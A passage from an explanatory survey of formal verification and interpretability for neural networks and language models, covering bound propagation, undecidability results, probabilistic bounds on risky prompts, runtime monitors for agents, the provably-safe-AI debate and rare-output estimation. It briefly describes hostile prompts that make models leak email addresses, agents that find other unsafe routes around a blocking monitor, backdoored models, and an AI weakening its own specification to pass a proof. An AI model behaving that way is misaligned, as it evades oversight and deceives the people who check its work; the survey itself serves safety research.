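Small losses of precision in the bounds grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Two such layers return (2x1, 2x2), so inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between −2 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats the first layer's two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the interval is about a thousand times too wide. Linear bounds are exact in this example because the layers are linear. In a transformer, each product, softmax and activation function makes the linear bounds somewhat looser, and later layers can magnify the error. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, about ten times as many as the deepest of these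 sentiment classifiers.

Long texts add to the computation, since attention reads every earlier token. State-space models, such as the Mamba family, avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at each token. Suppose the memory is a single number h, and each token replaces it with 0.5h + u, where an attacker can shift u by up to 0.1. The shift in h can then never exceed 0.2, however long the text, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extends this reasoning to small multi-layer models. Its certificates cover a block of text repeated any number of times before a document, with different changes in every copy. On one task, a type of model trained for this kept most of its certificates and more than 80% accuracy. However, these models had lost any detectable trace of a document after 4,096 tokens. The proof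 depends on this forgetting, so a chatbot that has to remember the start of a long conversation can't rely on it.

### What complexity theory rules out

Better bounds will not produce a method that works for every transformer. The theoretical results concern transformers that accept or reject texts, and whether a given one accepts any text at all. Anyone who could always answer this question could also prove that a model never reacts to a text in some forbidden way.

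*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for one class of transformers, it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts at least one input, which means that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. The proof assumes inputs of any length, attention that goes only to the highest-scoring positions, and numbers precise enough to encode positions exactly. The result still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the input length is limited or each number has a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable but remains computationally hard.

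Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (*Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025) studied transformers that attend to one position at a time and can restrict attention to earlier tokens. They showed that a transformer whose size grows only moderately with N can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so the shortest text it accepts can be about that long. This is over four billion tokens for N = 5 and a 309-digit number of tokens for N = 10. They also proved that checking whether two transformers accept the same texts is as hard as checking whether one transformer accepts any text at all. Their results also hold at fixed precision if the order of arithmetic operations is fixed.

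Verification becomes even harder when a model can write out its reasoning. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recounts that, according to almost every known result, transformers without this ability can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can also solve. With unlimited reasoning, they can simulate any computer program. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the softmax attention that real models use. One could therefore build a transformer that runs a given program step by step and writes "done" if the program halts. A general method for proving that a model never writes "done" would decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

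| Transformer | Is there an accepted text? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the highest scores, texts of any length, precision unlimited or growing with length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same, texts of at most n tokens | Decidable; NP-complete when n is written as n marks, NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits, any position encoding | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
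| Attention to one position, with masking | EXPSPACE-complete; by standard assumptions, at least doubly exponential time | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax attention with unlimited written reasoning | Undecidable, because it can simulate any program | Follows from Jiang, Hahn and colleagues |

A deployed model has a fixed number of bits, a maximum context and usually a limit on answer length. It therefore has finitely many states, so every such question about it has a computable answer in principle. In practice, the undecidability results matter less than the time needed to compute the answers. They also do not rule out methods that sometimes return "unknown", as bound propagation already does.

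Particular cases can also be much easier to verify than the worst case. C-RASP is a small programming language, based on counting, that describes what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and accepts if the closing ones never outnumbered the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one text. But Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, translated such programs into a language with mature verification tools, and needed at most 300 seconds per benchmark to learn a program from examples and verify it. However, the method does not prove that a particular trained transformer computes the same thing as the learned program.

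### Proofs about random answers

Ordinary verifiers assume that each input has one output, but a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. A useful statement about a prompt therefore bounds the probability that the answer passes some check.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds by exploring possible answers as a branching tree. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and uses the model to compute the probabilities of all its next tokens. It runs the check on each finished answer that it selects. The probability of passing is at least the total probability of the answers that have passed so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

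Suppose the model answers "No." with probability 0.7 and gives one particular leaked address with probability 0.2. The first answer passes and the second fails, so the chance of passing lies between 0.7 and 0.8, whatever the remaining answers contain. If the user requires at least 0.9, these bounds prove the prompt risky. Sampling would also reveal the leaked address quickly, but repeated samples of the same answer would not tighten the bounds.

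Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in most verification work. The method never bounds activations, so attention and depth don't make its results looser. Each task had 300 prompts, made by combining ordinary requests with hostile instructions. In the toxic-language check on Llama-3.3-70B, the method proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. A verifier that sampled answers at random within the same budget proved 34 risky and none safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

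These are proofs, but each covers only one prompt, one set of weights, one way of sampling tokens, and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The length limit is hard to raise. If every token of the most likely answer has probability 0.9, a 32-token answer has probability 0.03, which the search finds easily, but a 1,000-token answer has probability 10⁻⁴⁶. Unless failures show up early in the text, the search would account for almost none of the total probability, and the bounds would stay near 0 and 1.

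The check itself may also be wrong. The toxicity check was another neural network, and the check for insecure code was a set of pattern-matching rules. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so their guarantee is relative to the check.

To draw a conclusion about many prompts, they sampled prompts at random and counted the ones proved risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the hostile prompts in their privacy test would make any of the five models output a leaked email address with a probability above 10%. This statistical certificate applies only to the distribution they sampled from.

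The same method can test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 coding prompts and bounded the probability of a secure answer after each chain. Among chains whose draft code passed the security check, 22% in one reasoning model and 49% in another still had a proven probability above 10% of leading to an answer that failed it. Someone who judged the models by their reasoning alone would have missed these cases. The rates are rough because they come from only ten prompts.

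### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. The automaton reads a text one symbol at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, which it multiplies at each step by a fixed matrix specific to that symbol. A weighted sum of the final numbers gives the value of the text, such as its probability. Decades-old algorithms can compare two such automata or shrink them, so a faithful translation would let researchers apply those algorithms to transformers.

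The translation starts from the observation that attention computes a weighted average, which needs only two running totals. If the tokens so far have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, the total weight is 4, the weighted total is 70, and the average is 17.5. A third token with weight 4 and value 5 changes the totals to 8 and 90, for an average of 11.25. A recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time, can therefore reproduce attention exactly. (The published formulas divide by the total weight twice, but removing one division repairs them.)

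However, the weights depend on the query, which comes from the last token. The recurrent network has to receive that token before it starts, or keep separate totals for each of perhaps 100,000 possible last tokens. The construction also covers only one attention layer, with no MLP block and no information about positions.

The second step tabulates the recurrent network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a maximum length, then compresses the table into an automaton. With a two-letter alphabet and a maximum length of ten, there are 2,047 strings and 4.2 million combinations. With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, there are about 10²⁰ combinations. If the table is regular enough, the automaton is exact on short texts. Otherwise, its error depends on how well the compressed table fits the original. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real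 transformer because of the number of combinations, and they suspect that any similar approach would have the same problem.

They also describe a test that uses only samples from a model to determine, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model's distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The number of samples needed again grows with the number of possible strings.

| Result | Models | Property | Kind of evidence |
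|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers with up to 6 layers | The label survives a small move of one word's embedding | Proof |
| Xie and Alanwar | Small state-space models | The label survives changes to a repeated context of any length | Proof |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompts | Five models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | The probability that a short answer passes a check | Proof |
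| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | The same | The share of risky prompts in a distribution | Statistical certificate |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Language models such as Qwen3-4B | The probability of a good answer over a family of prompts | Statistical certificate |
| Agarwal and colleagues, translation | One attention layer | Agreement with an automaton on short texts, within an error bound | Proof, not yet applied |
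| Agarwal and colleagues, comparison by samples | Any model that generates text | Closeness to a known automaton | Statistical certificate |

### Checking the output instead of the network

Many uses of a language model don't require a guarantee about the model itself. If the model writes a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small conventional program can check the proof. A mistake by the model wastes time but can't get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker works. The computer scientist Alastair Donaldson (2026), who has worked on formal verification and software testing, considers a fallible author and a strict checker an ideal combination.

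The result is a guarantee about that one program, for every input its specification covers. Verifying the program avoids the obstacles above because a program written for the purpose can be short and orderly, unlike the network that wrote it. But the guarantee does not show how the network works, what objective guided its output or what it will write next. The checker would reach the same verdict if a person had written the program, and a model with a hidden backdoor can produce any number of correct proofs.

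The same tools can also verify the software that runs a model. The Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to do this for servers that answer requests to language models. Donaldson, who is part of the project, points out that such software has an unusually clear specification, because a transformer computes its next token by a definite mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that a server optimized for speed still computes that function. This would narrow the gap between the mathematical model and the running network, which attackers can exploit through rounding. The proof would not make the function itself safer, so a verified server would still run a backdoored model exactly as its weights prescribe.

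### Plans, tools and monitors

Verification is harder for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. The effect of an action depends on the tool as well as the model, so even a perfect description of the network wouldn't be enough to predict it.

One approach is to check an agent's plan before the agent starts. The developer writes a rule in a logic that can express order in time, for example that logging in must come before reading a customer's data. A program then checks the planned steps against the rule. This works for the plan as written, but it assumes the tool descriptions are right. If a step named "archive" also deletes the original but its description omits this, the program could wrongly prove that the plan deletes nothing.

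Translating a rule from English into logic is another source of error. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Incorrect translations often have correct syntax, so the checker accepts them and verifies the wrong rule.

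A runtime monitor instead checks each action just before it happens and blocks those that break a rule. If every action must pass through the monitor, its guarantee holds however the model behaves. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But a rule about single actions may not protect the whole task. For example, a ban on payments above £1,000 still allows an agent to make ten payments of £900, unless the monitor also keeps a running total.

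Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Even so, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding rests on one study, and they give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the figures could change a great deal. The mechanism is still plausible, since blocking an action does not give the agent a safe way to finish the task.

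### The dispute over provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should run advanced AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets their requirements. They expected AI to find the proofs, which are far easier to check than to find. They proposed using interpretability tools to extract what a network had learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about than a huge network.

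David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The guarantee is relative to the world model.

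Andrew Dickson disputed that last point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as its model of the world does. He thought sufficiently accurate models were out of reach for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, as were the measurements needed to initialize those models. Someone who receives a proof about a physical device must also inspect the device to check that it is the one described. He did not expect AI to remove these difficulties in time.

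Defenders of the approach, including Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to critics, answer that a world model can be cautious without being precise. For example, the proof about the car in a crosswind needs only a limit on how fast the wind changes, not a forecast of it. Engineers justify such limits with measurements and add a safety margin.

The reply works for cars, power grids and other systems whose behaviour engineers can bound in this way, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a reader might do with an answer, and a model conservative enough to cover every possibility would rule out nearly all answers. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a promise to make all advanced AI provably safe, but weak against guarantees for AI in a well-understood setting.

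The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the scheme since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. In May 2026 the programme issued a call for work on cybersecurity, and Keystone is one of the projects it funds. According to Donaldson, the call requires teams to build security-critical software good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and to rely on AI to make this affordable. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Software is the easiest place to apply the scheme because a programming language can have an exact mathematical meaning, which then provides much of the world model. Success with software would be valuable, but it would not test whether anyone can model biology or human behaviour well enough for the scheme.

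### After AI learned to write long proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro were right to count on AI to find proofs, and Dickson was too pessimistic on this point. Before AI could do this, verification took too much work for most software. seL4, a verified core for operating systems, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, and adding one feature later took around a person-year of further proof work. Donaldson dates the change to the models of late 2025. With no experience of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, he used AI to complete a sizeable proof in it, and he sees growing evidence that AI can also repair proofs after the code changes.

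When proofs take little effort, the work shifts to writing the specification, where the mistakes described for networks can recur. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification, whether or not anyone intended that. Donaldson therefore advises reviewing specifications with particular care and testing them on many random cases.

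Assumptions about the world need evidence other than proof. For example, a proof can show what follows from a limit on how fast the wind changes, but only measurements can show that the limit is right. AI may help collect and analyse the measurements, but a person or institution still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Proofs about large networks themselves have gained less so far. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, because a clever model cannot reduce the number of states a system has. A person or an AI can prove a theorem about infinitely many numbers in one page because the proof uses a structure the numbers share. To do the same for a trained network, someone would have to find a structure in its weights that lets one argument cover many cases.

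## Turning an explanation of a mechanism into a proof

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for structure in a network's weights, and a short proof has to use such structure. A correct account of a mechanism should therefore make possible a proof that takes less work than checking every input.

### Compact proofs for the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested this idea on their transformers that pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. Running one on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. The shorter proofs give only a lower bound on its accuracy.

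The head attends mostly to large integers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the integer increases by 1, so an integer gets about 3.4 times as much attention as an integer 1 smaller. On the input (60, 58, 10, 3), 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58, or 92% of the total.

The first shortcut works because the head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of two distracting integers can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. For example, in the input (60, 12, 5, 30), the last integer matters separately because the query comes from it. If the model is right on sequences such as (60, 12, 12, 30) and (60, 5, 5, 30), which keep the 60 and the final 30 and use only one other value, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to consider only the largest integer, the last one, one other value and its number of copies.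 Assuming the worst order each time, that leaves about 179,000 cases. The proof also computes each integer's contribution once and reuses it.

A second shortcut uses the attention pattern. Integers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the proof groups them and assumes that each does as much harm as the worst of them.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
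| First shortcut | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Both shortcuts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Both shortcuts, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the work about four-million-fold and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The bound drops because the proof counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any simplified version of it, even when the model gets the original input right.

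The correction in the last row is for a quantity that appears in two terms. Bounding the terms separately ignores that the quantity has the same value in both, which can make the bound too loose. For example, if y lies between 0 and 10, interval arithmetic gives y + (−y) a lower bound of −10, although the sum is always 0. Moving the part that depends on the shared quantity from one term to the other before bounding them avoids this problem.

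### Why small unexplained errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Their product is very close to one simple pattern, in which larger integers get higher scores. This pattern has a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the resulting errors to combine in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof showed nothing useful about accuracy.

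Simple addition has the same problem. If 10,000 unexplained contributions are each 0.01 in size and have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why the contributions cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists. They compare a proof to an ablation that sets every unexplained part to its most damaging value.

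The bound can also help measure the quality of the explanation. Models that followed the simple attention pattern more closely got tighter bounds when the method of proof was held fixed, though in the clearest case this accounted for only about 41% of the variation. A weak bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad, since correcting for shared variables doubled the bound without changing the account of the mechanism.

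### Later compact proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a square, into a third. The paper's new explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did, which supports the claim that the earlier ones were incomplete.

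*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It adds that a useful bound generally requires a causal explanation of the mechanism. This can hold only for short proofs, since a bound can also be proved by running the model on every input, which requires no explanation.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a recipe that would remove this step. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The recipe bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

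error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the bound is 36.4 after six layers. With current crosscoders, the bounds are useless for whole models but not for a single MLP layer.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof considers features one at a time. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average 30% of the total input from features. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes proofs easier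 but has not yet produced a useful bound for a whole model.

### Certifying a circuit over a region

Gross and colleagues used an explanation to shorten a proof. Hadad and colleagues instead checked an explanation by joining the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. An ordinary verifier could then certify that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region.

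A second kind of certificate concerns the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. The researchers required the circuit to work with every combination of values that the region's inputs can produce. Circuits found by replacing those activations with zeros or averages passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled → certified | Time to certify over inputs | Time to certify over replacement values |
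|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 → 19.2 filters | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 → 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 → 29.6 filters | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 → 6.8 filters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The networks are small ones of the kind used in the verification competition, and even the largest circuits certified over inputs averaged only about 66 filters. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image.

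Removing parts one at a time can also stop too early, when some parts could still be removed together. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that combines six parts with XOR and always outputs x2. The first part computes x2, and the second and third both compute x1. In a circuit of these three parts, removing any one gives the wrong output, but removing the second and third together leaves a correct circuit of one part. They prove that, under certain conditions, requiring both kinds of certificate rules out such cases.

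The final circuit may still not be unique. In the same network, the first part alone gives x2, and so does a pair of parts that compute x1 and "x1 XOR x2". Neither circuit contains a smaller one that works.

### Explanations for machines

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might avoid the compounding errors by estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made such estimates its main aim. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation, written in a formal language, that may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm, not a person, would use it to estimate the network's average behaviour.

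Suppose an alarm sounds only when three conditions hold, and the explanation shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one in a million inputs, the alarm sounds for about one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for the alarm to sound would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every architecture has an algorithm that can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, with about the same amount of computation, if it receives a suitable explanation of the weights. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The explanation can be at most proportional in length to the weights. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC gives the network a second input, the context,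 and requires good estimates on average over random contexts.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm checks 100 inputs and finds that they all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it would still estimate an average of 0 for the remaining inputs. This restriction matters if a model might behave well on the inputs its developers test but badly on others.

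The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason for not waiting until training ends. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless.

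### Beating sampling on random networks

The example network's average output is easy to estimate without samples. If x1 and x2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, x1 − x2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. After ReLU, its mean is √2/√(2π), or about 0.564. The other neuron has the same mean, so the average output is 1.128, which is exactly right. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.009.

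In deeper networks, activations are no longer normally distributed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by tracking the averages, variances and correlations of each layer's activations, along with higher-order corrections called cumulants. They tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons don't measure running time, and the current code spends most of its time on minor steps.

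The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling would almost always have given an estimate of 0.

However, the guarantees cover only random weights. Training adds structure that the algorithm can't yet account for. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, says that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". There is also no method yet for handling real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot, whose distribution has no formula.

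### Estimating rare outputs of language models

For trained language models there are only rougher methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four of them on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would give a certain token the highest probability, on random sequences from one of eight precisely defined sources, such as Spanish tokens or hexadecimal characters. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion runs per source and model, while each method was limited to about 65,536 runs.

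Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the rare token and then corrects for the bias. For example, an input drawn 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The other two extrapolate from activations or logits on ordinary inputs, so the rare token doesn't have to appear.

| Method | How it works | Loss, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
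| Best constant guess | Gives every token the same probability | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest one | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits each final activation in two and recombines the halves of different activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | Adjusts the probabilities at each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
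| Importance sampling, random walk | Changes one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the rare token's logit | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss for a true probability p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The best result on the largest model, 1.48, is about the loss from always guessing eleven times too high. Even that score came after Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities.

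Importance sampling performed best, but it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives the probability. ARC is interested in extrapolation because of such cases. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate might also reduce a behaviour that no one has ever triggered.

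Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the fitted adjustment wouldn't be available in real use, where the true probabilities are unknown. They propose a loss that stays finite when a method answers 0 and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduce a method that reaches a rare event in stages, much as six successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-million event. When both kinds of error counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could score best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

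All these tests concern a single output token. A model that carries out a harmful plan writes thousands of tokens and uses tools, and neither study estimates the probability of behavior like that.

### How far full understanding has got

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* is a set of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the explanation leaves little to coincidence. To measure this, ARC adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation. The total should not exceed the bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

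Three of the networks read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

**10 parameters, two numbers.** The network's output consists of a few linear pieces. Checking each piece predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of selection in training.

For the 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of pieces to check. The resulting estimate of the network's 98.5% accuracy is about as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

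The network has 432 parameters and takes ten numbers as input. It has too many pieces to check, so ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and four others perform related calculations. The remaining 11 of the 16 neurons are mostly too densely connected to describe in this way. Despite substantial effort, ARC could not use this partial account to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy in a way that competes with sampling, and it has posed this as an open challenge.

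The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied are about 19 times larger than this network, but their proofs met a different standard. A proved bound of 95.3% is certain, but it is a much worse estimate of the true accuracy, 99.92%, than 10,000 random tests would give. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, has about 20 million times as many parameters as the network that ARC failed to explain.

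Supporters of pragmatic interpretability can reply that useful work doesn't require full understanding. The partial account of the 432-parameter network helped ARC design a better one by hand, which reached 99% accuracy but used 22 neurons instead of 16. Researchers used the account of how a sparse transformer counts brackets to predict correctly that it would fail on long lists, without explaining the rest of the model. ARC says it cares more about applications such as estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake, and that partial success there could be useful.

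The reply is convincing when an experiment can check the result, such as a predicted failure or a repair. It does not help to show that a model will almost never do something. The cause of a rare failure may lie in the part of the model that nobody has explained, as it did when the example network had a third neuron.
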